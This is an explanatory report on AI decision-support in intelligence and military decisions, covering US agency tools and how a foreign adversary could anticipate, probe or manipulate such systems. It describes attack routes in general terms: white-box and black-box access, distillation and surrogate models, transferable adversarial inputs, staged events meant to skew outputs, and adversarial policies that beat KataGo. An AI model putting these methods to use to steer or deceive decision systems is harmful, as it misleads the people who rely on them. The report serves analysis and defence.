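# AI in National Security Decisions and How Adversaries Could Anticipate or Probe It

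## What decision-support AI is and what an adversary would want to know about it

Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and military staffs use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming information, draft assessments and rank options. A decision-support system is software that does this work and leaves the decision to a person. A foreign adversary who learns how such a system behaves may be able to predict the decisions it influences, or feed it material that skews its output.

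In a hypothetical case, a state moves three brigades towards a neighbour's border and announces an exercise. An analyst in the neighbour's capital has satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and reports on the same exercise from earlier years. She asks an AI model whether the movements mean an exercise or an attack. Within a minute, it produces a two-page assessment that they are probably an exercise, with moderate confidence and four reasons. She corrects the name of a unit and sends the assessment to the duty officer, who decides to leave the alert level unchanged, largely because of the model's answer.

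Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, list "early warning of preparations for war" among the tasks that governments and companies have proposed for AI, but they are wary of it. Weather forecasters have long records, dense networks of instruments and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts hold for only about a week. Nobody has comparable resources for predicting the intentions of a foreign general staff. More data would not remove all of the uncertainty. A thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next, and the choice of a general who has not yet made up his mind is similarly hard to predict.

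### What sits behind the answer

The analyst's tool is built around a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next word fragment. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce answers that differ in wording and sometimes disagree.

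Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines as often as they like, with nobody watching. Some developers publish their models' weights. The US telecommunications agency NTIA uses the term "open foundation model" for a powerful general-purpose model whose weights are open to the public. Other developers keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers. Several companies offer their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, this way.

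A general model has no information specific to the ministry using it, and there are three common ways to adapt it to the work. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen body of data, such as old intelligence assessments, which changes its weights. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and sends the relevant ones to the model along with the question. The third method is to give the model standing instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), calls these the system prompt, a plain-language description of the job that developers place ahead of whatever the user types. "Prompt" on its own means everything the model receives when someone wants an answer: the instructions, the retrieved documents and the question.

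In the border case, the prompt might contain an order to state confidence levels, last year's report on the exercise, this morning's summary of the satellite images and the analyst's one-line question. Omitting last year's report may change the answer, even though the model's weights stay the same. No one in the analyst's organisation may well know every part of the system. NIST points out that in this kind of AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application on top.

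### Not a weapon, though the line can blur

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. These weapons don't have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system does not carry out attacks. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort its possible functions into describing (flagging the relevant image), forecasting (where enemy troops will move) and recommending (which course of action looks best). One system may do any or all of these. The analyst's tool describes and forecasts. It would also have made a recommendation if it had advised the officer to leave the alert level unchanged.

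The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier fires on the bus, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the safety of decision-support systems depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they see. The law also focuses on the people using a system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that they, not the system, must comply with the law of war.

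The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons depends partly on the mode a system is in. The same American Patriot air-defence hardware can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, or an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The difference in scope is clearer away from the moment of firing. Autonomous weapons carry out attacks, while decision support can also help staffs draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards.

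Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American practice, that having a human between the system and the final action offers less protection than the organisation chart suggests. They note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support, on the presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact. They object that the software has already narrowed the choice before the human arrives. In their example, an analyst picks from a ranked list of targets, asks for strike options, and, when the target prepares to move, asks for new options using only the aircraft already on station. The analyst makes every choice, but only from options the system has selected. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may then reduce the officer's approval to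 a formality.

To fool an autonomous weapon, an adversary has to fool its sensors and software. With decision-support AI, a person also reviews the output and may catch the error or accept it, so the adversary has reason to study that person's habits too.

### Three things worth wanting

An adversary's most modest aim is to anticipate a decision. Before moving its three brigades, the state in our example would like to know how many it can send without prompting the neighbour to raise the alert. Even without touching the neighbour's system, it would benefit from a good enough guess about how the system weighs brigades against, say, field hospitals. It would also help to know how the people involved think. In *An Emerging Risk*, Johnson, a US Army strategist writing in his own name, worries that the questions officers type into AI tools reveal this.

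A second aim is to find what the system misses. AI models tend to fail when conditions differ from those of their training, and the operator may not notice. Probasco and colleagues give the example of models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In intelligence, the dangerous case is an event without precedent. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that before the Cuban missile crisis the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had not put offensive missiles there, since they had never done such a thing before. Brenner, who once headed US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on historical data is inclined to make the same error. Human analysts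 made it without AI, but an adversary who found such a blind spot in a copy of a model could check it many times before relying on it.

The third aim is to steer the output, so that the two pages describe an attack as an exercise. This is the most ambitious of the three aims and the one that computer-security researchers have studied most. NIST classes it as an integrity violation, meaning interference that makes a system produce what the attacker wants. NIST's taxonomy also has categories for knocking a system out of service, extracting private information from it and getting round its restrictions on misuse. It has no category for correctly guessing what a system will conclude by studying a different, public model, which involves no intrusion for a security team to detect.

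The activities behind these aims differ in how much contact with the system they require. Anticipating requires none. Probing means giving the system chosen inputs, or staging events it will observe, to learn how it responds, without yet trying to change the decision. Manipulating uses inputs to change the decision. The defender may not be able to tell probing from manipulation at first. A column of lorries driving to the border and back at night could be a test of what the neighbour notices, an effort to make such columns look routine before the real one, or a movement unrelated to the system.

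### How close can the adversary get?

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *AI Model Access* covers forms of access ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals down to access to the physical environment where its data is collected. Four points in that range matter here.

An adversary with the model's weights, and ideally its training data and design as well, can test its own copy as often as it likes. Security researchers call this white-box access. NIST says the main reason to analyse it is to test systems against the worst case. *Safeguarding AI*, an R Street Institute primer for policymakers, calls the assumption of complete access unrealistic for commercial models held by their owners.

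With **black-box access**, an adversary can send inputs and see outputs but has neither the weights nor the code. Given enough inputs and outputs, the adversary can use distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's outputs to imitate it. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the result as a functional copy. The adversary can realistically expect only a rough imitation, because research that NIST cites found that exact extraction is impossible and that even a different model with equivalent behaviour is, in general, prohibitively hard to compute.

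An adversary with only a **surrogate model** cannot reach the system and studies a stand-in instead. According to MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, the stand-in may be a model the adversary trains on similar data, a replica made from the target's answers (which requires earlier black-box access), or a ready-made model. The method has promise because, as NIST reports, inputs designed to fool one model often fool others. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* adds that many applications run on the same few models and so share their vulnerabilities. Whether one model's judgement about troop movements carries over to another as readily as these inputs do is a separate and harder question.

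An adversary may see **nothing but the state's visible behaviour**, meaning its alerts, deployments, diplomatic statements and published doctrine. He can still influence the AI's input by putting things in front of the state's satellites, but he cannot see the two pages the AI produces. He sees only what the state does afterwards, which may have had several other causes.

An outsider studying a classified system will usually have to rely on a surrogate or on visible behaviour. This is an inference from how states guard secrets, not a measured frequency. A classified network has no open connection to the internet, its users need clearance, and both the questions and the answers are secret. A foreign service would need an agent inside or a successful break-in just to type a question into the analyst's tool. A service with either might well prefer to steal the finished assessment, which is worth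 more than a chance to experiment on the software that drafted it.

There are exceptions. Spies sometimes get inside, and staff also use commercial tools for unclassified work, where an adversary may be able to buy a subscription to the same model. Another exception is a classified system built on a model with open weights. The adversary can legally hold the original weights, but if the ministry has secretly fine-tuned the model, they are still only a surrogate. The two models are closely related, but the adversary has no easy way to find out how closely.

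### The model is not the system

An adversary who obtained the exact weights, including any fine-tuning, would still lack the standing instructions, the document store and that morning's satellite summary. Even a complete copy of all these would start to go out of date the day after the theft, because the document store changes daily. The adversary would also lack the officer who uses the system. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to judge the human and the machine together, as a single system in a given context, and the same advice applies to anyone trying to predict what the two will do.

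An example with invented numbers shows how much the extra layers reduce the accuracy of an adversary's forecast. The question has two possible answers, attack or exercise, and the officer either follows the system's answer or does the opposite. The adversary's surrogate agrees with the real system 80 per cent of the time. The officer follows the real system 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the surrogate agreed with it. The adversary forecasts the officer's choice correctly when the surrogate matches the system and the officer follows it (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56), and also when the surrogate is wrong and the officer does the opposite of what the system says, since the errors cancel (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). The forecast is therefore right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for forecasting the system's answer alone and 50 per cent for a coin toss.

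If automation bias leads the officer to follow the system 95 times in 100, the adversary's forecast comes true 77 per cent of the time (0.76 + 0.01), even though the adversary has learned nothing new about the model. An outsider therefore gains more from studying the model when people check the system less.

People also shape the result before anyone types a question. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of practitioners, starts from the premise that what decision-makers believe AI can do matters as much as what it can do, because misjudging it leads them to over-rely on it in one area and neglect it in another. And no assessment will change some people's minds. Brenner notes that in 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to.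 An adversary who knew about that certainty could have predicted the response to almost any warning without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

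## Where AI sits in intelligence analysis and national security decisions

By the time the analyst asks whether the three brigades are there for an exercise or an attack, other people and software have already shaped the answer. Somebody pointed a satellite at the border, and software may have picked the dozen photographs she sees from thousands. Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, delivery and decision. The decision raises new questions, which start the cycle again. Real work is less tidy, but the cycle helps show where software is used and what people still do.

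*AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers can't sit in on a foreign cabinet or look at a missile site themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to do the observing and "sense-making" for them. Services now delegate part of both jobs to software. The duty officer in the border case therefore depends on two delegations, and he may know little about the second.

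Most public information about AI in intelligence analysis and national security decisions concerns the United States, and much of it comes from speeches by officials with a programme to promote. Such speeches are good evidence that a system exists, but not of how well it works.

### Collection and processing

Satellites can't photograph everything at once, so a collection manager has to decide whether the next pass covers a border or a missile base elsewhere. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, uses AI to help reconcile such competing requests. Its principal deputy director, William Adkins, said in August 2026 that AI also helps test spacecraft, calibrate equipment and run a growing fleet as a single system, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

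The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses the pictures, has plans for this step too. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a service that will continuously offer options to collection managers, based on the satellites' limits, standing needs and sudden events. The manager will still choose, but if the software ranks the border low on the morning the brigades move, there may be no photograph to analyse, and careful work at the later steps cannot make up for that. Brenner describes a similar gap of 38 days, when there were no photographs of Cuba.

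Processing turns what the sensors collect into something a person can use. For images, NGA's main tool is NGA Maven, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. It uses computer vision models, which learn from labelled examples to recognise objects in images and video. In the border case, such software would mark each vehicle, sort tanks from lorries, and alert an analyst that a field that was empty last week now holds sixty vehicles. The analyst checks the alert and decides what it means. People also have to label the examples the models learn from. NGA reports that it planned to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, probably over several years.

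In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said Maven had 20,000 active users working through more than 35 military tools, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). There is much less evidence about its accuracy. NGA lists among Maven's successes that it has been improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no test results alongside the claim.

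A second NGA programme, ASPEN, is meant to give early warning. It builds a baseline of normal activity over time at known places so that departures stand out, and it searches for unusual activity elsewhere. Whether such a baseline helps with the three brigades depends on the past activity it includes. If the neighbour has held the same exercise every autumn, troops at the border in autumn will count as normal.

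Sound and text follow a similar route at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and has long used software to sort them. An internal document in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, a collection leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, lists language identification, speaker search, machine translation in over 70 languages and software that turns images of text into searchable text. According to the document, speaker search is used to check whether a speaker has provided good information before, and machine translation is used to judge whether a text deserves a careful translation by a human linguist. The software was meant to help decide what people should spend time on, and linguists still produced the authoritative translations.

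Speaker identification also worked on old recordings. The Intercept (2018) described a January 2006 NSA memo in which analysts used it to match recordings of Ronald Pelton, who had telephoned the Soviets and was later convicted of espionage. According to the memo, the technology could have exposed him much earlier.

Generative AI, which writes text, is a more recent addition. The NSA's director said that more than 7,000 of the agency's analysts had begun using it within a year, though he called the tools "piloted capabilities" and included ordinary business work in the count (Defense One, *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says*, 2024). Two years later, the NSA still described much of this as yet to come. David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so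 much more". He expected AI to help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

Errors in sorting intercepted calls are harder to catch than errors in translating them. A linguist who listens to a call can hear that the machine got a word wrong. But if the software wrongly ranks the call as unimportant, nobody listens to it or learns of the mistake. The human check that the NSA emphasises in public doesn't address this. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, promised that a human will always "double-, triple-check", but he was talking about compliance with surveillance law, and a lawful search can still miss an important conversation.

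### Analysis at the CIA

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has said the most publicly about the next step, in which an analyst combines the information and reaches a judgement.

US intelligence agencies started using generative AI with open sources. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using a CIA tool called Osiris on unclassified and commercially available data. Osiris writes summaries with notes on where the information came from, and analysts can then question it through a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). It ran on several commercial models. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, would not name them or say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

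Two months later another CIA official, Lakshmi Raman, who directed the agency's work on AI, told a conference that analysts were using generative AI in classified settings to search, write, brainstorm and produce counter-arguments, Defense One (2024) reported. Producing counter-arguments is the most interesting use for the border case. An analyst who already thinks "exercise" can ask for the best case for "attack". This takes her a minute and may expose an assumption that she shares with a colleague.

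Software also affects which events get analysts' attention. Before generative AI, the CIA was already using simpler programs to alert analysts at home to important developments. Because the details were classified, analysts learned only that there was something they should come in and look at. If brigades move at two in the morning, a ranking by software may determine whether anyone reads about it before the workday begins.

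Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public account of the agency's AI plans in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency intends to put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, and flag trends. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the coworkers will be in all of the platforms within two years. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

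The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a report by Politico, says that the CIA tested 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation. That figure counts experiments, so it doesn't show how many of the projects analysts now rely on.

More importantly, accounts disagree about how much people were involved in producing the report. Semafor describes it as "written without human involvement" and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted the speech, describes it as "AI-assisted". The first two descriptions could mean that software chose the material, wrote the text and sent it out, while the third could mean that an analyst had software write a draft and then worked on it. The CIA has not published the report or disclosed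 its subject or readers, so it would be unwise to rely much on the claim that it was fully autonomous.

Ellis said that the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but this seems slightly inconsistent with the list of tasks. The key judgements are the conclusions of an assessment and the part a busy reader is most likely to read. An analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion starts from an answer she did not reach herself. She can reject it, but there is no public information on how often analysts do so, or whether they do so less as the drafts improve.

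*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times article published in The Star, describes another CIA tool, a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency developed it over about two years. Teams of analysts have long used secret and public information to write profiles that predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. The analyst in the border case could ask the neighbouring country's virtual president what he would do if the country across the border raised its alert level.

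The CIA's virtual leaders stand in for real ones whom the agency can't question directly. They give fluent answers, but the CIA has published nothing on how often they behave like the real leaders. Mulchandani praised the tool for being quick and cheap to deploy, which doesn't show that it is accurate. An adversary that used its own model to anticipate American decisions would be copying an American practice.

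Some in the field think prediction will be the main use. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, expects war-gaming to be the "killer app". Anshu Roy told Fortune that the ability to predict what adversaries will do may be among the biggest shifts the field has seen. Roy runs Rhombus Power, which sells such predictions using a system that draws on more than 5,000 streams of data. He may still be right, but Probasco and colleagues' case for caution about forecasting a general's intentions also applies to his product.

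### What reaches the decision-maker

Before an assessment is released, colleagues normally check its sources, other agencies comment and a senior analyst approves the text. NGA has removed some of these steps for some products. In June 2025 Whitworth said that the agency was sending out intelligence that no human had handled, in a standard border labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he considered the label important so that commanders, the defence secretary and the president could ask additional questions. He said this ten months before Ellis's speech, so American leaders were receiving machine-made intelligence before the CIA's report, which was a first for the CIA and perhaps for written analysis.

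The label shows whether a machine analysed the image or only handled its distribution. Software also generates the label, using information about the product. NGA declined to release an image of the label or its full wording, so outsiders can't judge how much a hurried reader would learn from it. Whitworth said a human may need to double-check the machine's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

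Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued at the April 2026 summit that analysts should experiment broadly with AI without exposing policymakers to unrefined output. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief envisions nearly the opposite, with an ambassador querying an AI system himself and getting an up-to-date, validated assessment in the half hour before a meeting. According to the piece, elements of this exist today. If this becomes normal, there will be no analyst in between to correct errors like the wrong unit name in the border case, and validation will have to happen somewhere else.

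The agencies haven't settled how this should work, and Ellis has said that CIA analysts are still experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. The Cipher Brief piece lists open questions, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves and how a reader can tell a machine's synthesis from a person's judgement. Agencies have long faced similar questions about human sources, but they can at least record how often a source has been right. A model that its supplier replaces every few months doesn't stay the same long enough to build up much of a record.

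At the last step, a person makes the decision, though AI can set out options or estimate consequences. CIA director John Ratcliffe gave the official position in June 2026, saying that "only people can decide which path to follow". The same speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), also shows the pressure to adopt technology quickly, as he promised to take "smart risks" and not wait for a risk-free approach. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year.

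### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The armed forces have more staff officers than the intelligence agencies have analysts, and AI reaches them in two rather different ways.

The Maven Smart System is a specialised system that people often confuse with NGA Maven, which has the same origin. NGA Maven finds objects in imagery, while the Maven Smart System combines many kinds of military data. Palantir built it, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs it. Staffs use it to follow a battle on a shared map, choose targets and match them with available weapons. Detections from NGA Maven feed into other platforms, so a mistake about a lorry in an image can carry over to a map and then to a list of proposed targets. The mistake looks more certain at each step because it is further removed from the original image.

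GenAI.mil is a general-purpose website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give about three million military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work, beginning with Google's Gemini. People mostly use it for tasks such as summarising regulations and writing emails, which are not national security decisions. But staff work consists of such tasks, and an officer who gets used to asking a chatbot about supply schedules may well start asking it about courses of action.

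In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that told the department to become an "AI-first" force. It called for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. One of its flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The strategy describes intentions rather than fielded equipment. A White House directive on national security AI gave similar direction in June 2026, instructing defence and intelligence agencies to give their people the most advanced models without delay.

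Regional commands had started adopting AI on their own. Brigadier General David Elsen, an intelligence officer at US Indo-Pacific Command, told the April summit that not adopting AI carries more risk than adopting it. SCSP reports that his command uses AI in all seven of the military's "joint warfighting functions". It also reports that technical staff work alongside commanders to field tools in as little as three months, including ChatDIA, a chatbot associated with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

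AI models used for classified work have to run on systems approved for classified information. During 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI and other companies to run commercial models on its classified networks. Defense One, writing about the NSA, points out that an agency with "access" to a model may be using a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. The type of access affects who besides the agency could see its questions, which matters to an adversary. NGA has also started to train leading commercial models on its own reporting, according to MeriTalk (2025).

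Suppliers also have views on how customers should use their models. Defense One reported that early in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to loosen its rules against surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company's products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was still going on in August. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI.

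During the dispute, the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency then temporarily lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, because of a separate dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. An adversary following the news would have learned which supplier's model the NSA was using, roughly what for, and when parts of the agency had to manage without it. The adversary would also have learned that any forecast based on one model could suddenly become outdated.

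### What is known from operations

The evidence on operations is weaker than the publicity suggests. Whitworth reported that NGA Maven had substantially shortened the time it takes to work through a target, but that result came from exercises. Exercises are a fair test of speed but a less reliable test of judgement, because their designers know what is on the ground and no opponent with a plan of their own is trying very hard to fool the software.

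In his speech, Ratcliffe credits the CIA with the intelligence behind the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the rescue of an American airman shot down over Iran in 2026. He calls the search for the airman "technology-enabled" but doesn't attribute any of the three operations to AI, although he was speaking to a technology audience. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the Venezuelan operation, but what the model contributed is not publicly known.

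The largest claim is about the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026. According to the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, which would be about 340 a day. The piece gives no source for the number. More importantly, AI's role is unclear, because "support" could mean that software proposed the targets or that it formatted coordinates people had already chosen. There is also no count of the proposals that officers rejected.

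### Outside the United States

Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. Sir Richard Moore, who led it until 2025, told the April summit that AI shortens the time between collecting battlefield information and acting on it. The British Army tested a system called ASGARD in Estonia in May 2025. It connects sensors, AI software and weapons in a network so that a unit can find and strike targets sooner.

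In March 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs its military operations. This makes cooperation with American forces easier. But because NATO and the United States use closely related software to understand a war, a weakness that an adversary finds in one system may also exist in the other.

Most of what is known about China's use of AI in this area comes from research papers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it on military dialogues to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Such a paper is proof of interest and a prototype, but not of use, and there has been no public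 sign that any Chinese headquarters uses the tool. American officials assessing China have the same difficulty as Chinese analysts assessing the CIA's 300 projects, because it is much easier to learn that a tool exists than whether anyone relies on it.

Israel is the exception, because people who used a system there have described how they used it. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, but still authorised its use early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying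 that it does not use AI to identify suspected militants and that the system was a database that helps analysts cross-check sources.

The two versions contradict each other on what the system was for, but both could be right about the rules. An army may require analysts to examine every name independently, while an analyst with hundreds of names to check during a war may spend only 20 seconds on each.

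### How much the output counts

Because of this gap between rule and habit, official assurances reveal little about how decisions are made in practice. Ellis, Kosiba, Ratcliffe and Whitworth all say that people remain in charge, and there is no reason to think they are insincere, but they are describing who has the authority to decide. An adversary would want to know how often that person does what the software suggests. In the previous section's invented example, the adversary's forecast improved as the officer followed the system more often. No agency has published how often people follow any real system's suggestions.

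Agencies publish figures on how far the software has spread, including 20,000 users of NGA Maven, 7,000 analysts at the NSA, and 300 projects at the CIA. These figures don't show whether a tool has changed any important decision, since even one with three users may have done so if one of them briefs the president. NGA's label comes closer because it shows that machine-made products reach the top of the government. It remains unknown how a president uses such a product alongside a briefing from a trusted person.

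Some of the missing information probably exists. In August 2021 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA announced a joint evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, and they finished it in October 2022. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, noted in a request for the NSA's records on AI that neither body had released the report by March 2024, even in declassified form. Some of this secrecy is justified. A published table of how often officers overrule each software system would be among the most useful things an adversary could read, though it would be just as useful to a legislator who wanted to know whether officers check the software's output.

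## What an adversary gains by predicting a decision

Suppose the neighbour in the border case raises its alert level whenever four brigades come near the frontier, and the other state finds this out and sends three to avoid triggering the alert. The neighbour's rule may be sensible, but the other state can now plan around it. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, sending three brigades is a best response, the move that does best against a given choice by the opponent. Game theory also offers a way to estimate how much the other state gains from knowing the rule.

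### Two sites and one guard

A defender has two sites, A and B, and can watch only one at a time. Site A is more valuable. The table shows what an attacker gains, and the defender loses the same amount.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender watches A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender watches B | 3 | 0 |

If the defender always watches A and the attacker knows it, the attacker takes B and gains 1. Always watching B would be worse, since the attacker would take A and gain 3.

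The defender can improve on both by choosing at random with fixed odds, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose it watches A with probability 3/4. An attack on A then succeeds one time in four and gains 0.75 on average (1/4 × 3). An attack on B succeeds three times in four and also gains 0.75 on average (3/4 × 1). Any other odds would make one of the sites a better target. The defender could publish these odds, because the attacker gains 0.75 on average whichever site it picks.

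Now suppose the attacker can also foresee each day's choice with accuracy q, which is at least 1/2 and is the same whichever site the defender is watching. It attacks the site that it expects to be unwatched. Three quarters of the time the defender is at A, and a correct forecast sends the attacker to B for a gain of 1. In the remaining quarter a correct forecast sends it to A for a gain of 3. A wrong forecast sends it to the watched site, where it gains nothing. The average gain is therefore

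(3/4 × q × 1) + (1/4 × q × 3) = 1.5q.

An attacker whose forecast is right half the time (q = 0.5) gains 0.75, the same as it would without a forecast. It gains 1.2 at q = 0.8 and 1.5 at q = 1. The defender can make the odds of each choice public as long as it keeps the actual choice secret.

A bad enough leak makes a random schedule worse than a fixed one. Once q exceeds two thirds, the attacker's gain of 1.5q is more than 1, and the defender would lose less by openly watching A every day. With the two accuracies from the earlier duty-officer example, 62 and 77 per cent, the attacker would gain 0.93 and about 1.16. So whether the officer checks the software can determine whether a random schedule is still worthwhile.

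A defender that knew about the leak could reduce some of the damage. If the attacker's forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, watching A on twelve days in thirteen lowers the attacker's average gain from 1.2 to about 0.92. But the defender would need to know how accurate the forecasts are, and attackers don't usually disclose that.

### When part of the choice leaks

Airports already use randomised schedules of this kind. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) mentions one system at Los Angeles International Airport and another for airports in general. The deployed systems are designed on the assumption that an attacker knows the probabilities behind the schedule but sees nothing of that day's schedule. This is optimistic, since an attacker can observe a checkpoint by walking past it.

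Xu and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets, in which the defender averages a result of 0 if no information leaks. They then consider an attacker who can see whether target 1 is guarded. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, seeing target 1 reveals where both guards are, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. Randomising among all six possible pairs, while guarding each target as often as before, improves this to −8/9. The best plan achieves −1/3 by always guarding target 1 and randomising only where the other guard goes. The attacker can then predict what it will see at target 1, so it learns nothing by looking.

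*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) warns that an opponent may learn a randomised choice from the procedure that produced it, even though randomising is meant to stop the opponent from deducing the choice or spotting a habit. The means of choosing, recording and communicating the decision must therefore stay out of the opponent's reach, along with any advance preparations. If software recommends which site to watch and the officer nearly always agrees, the recommendation is part of that procedure and needs the same protection as the order. The random variation in a language model's answers is not a substitute for a mixed strategy, because nobody has set its odds to suit the stakes.

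### Beating a superhuman Go program

The defender in the two-site game can calculate the right odds, but in most real problems nobody can, so any strategy that people or machines use for them has weak spots. Exploitability measures this weakness as what the best possible opponent gains against a strategy, minus what that opponent would gain against perfect play. Always watching A has an exploitability of 0.25 (1 − 0.75), always watching B has 2.25, and the three-quarters mix has zero.

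The board game Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many to calculate how exploitable a Go program is. But researchers can train an opponent against the program and see how often it wins, which shows that the program is at least that exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

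The researchers trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only data from the adversary's own turns. It could query the copy for its move in any position but could not see its weights. The first version learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

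They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. When KataGo searched far enough ahead to play well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against the original program and almost 96 per cent against the repaired one. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

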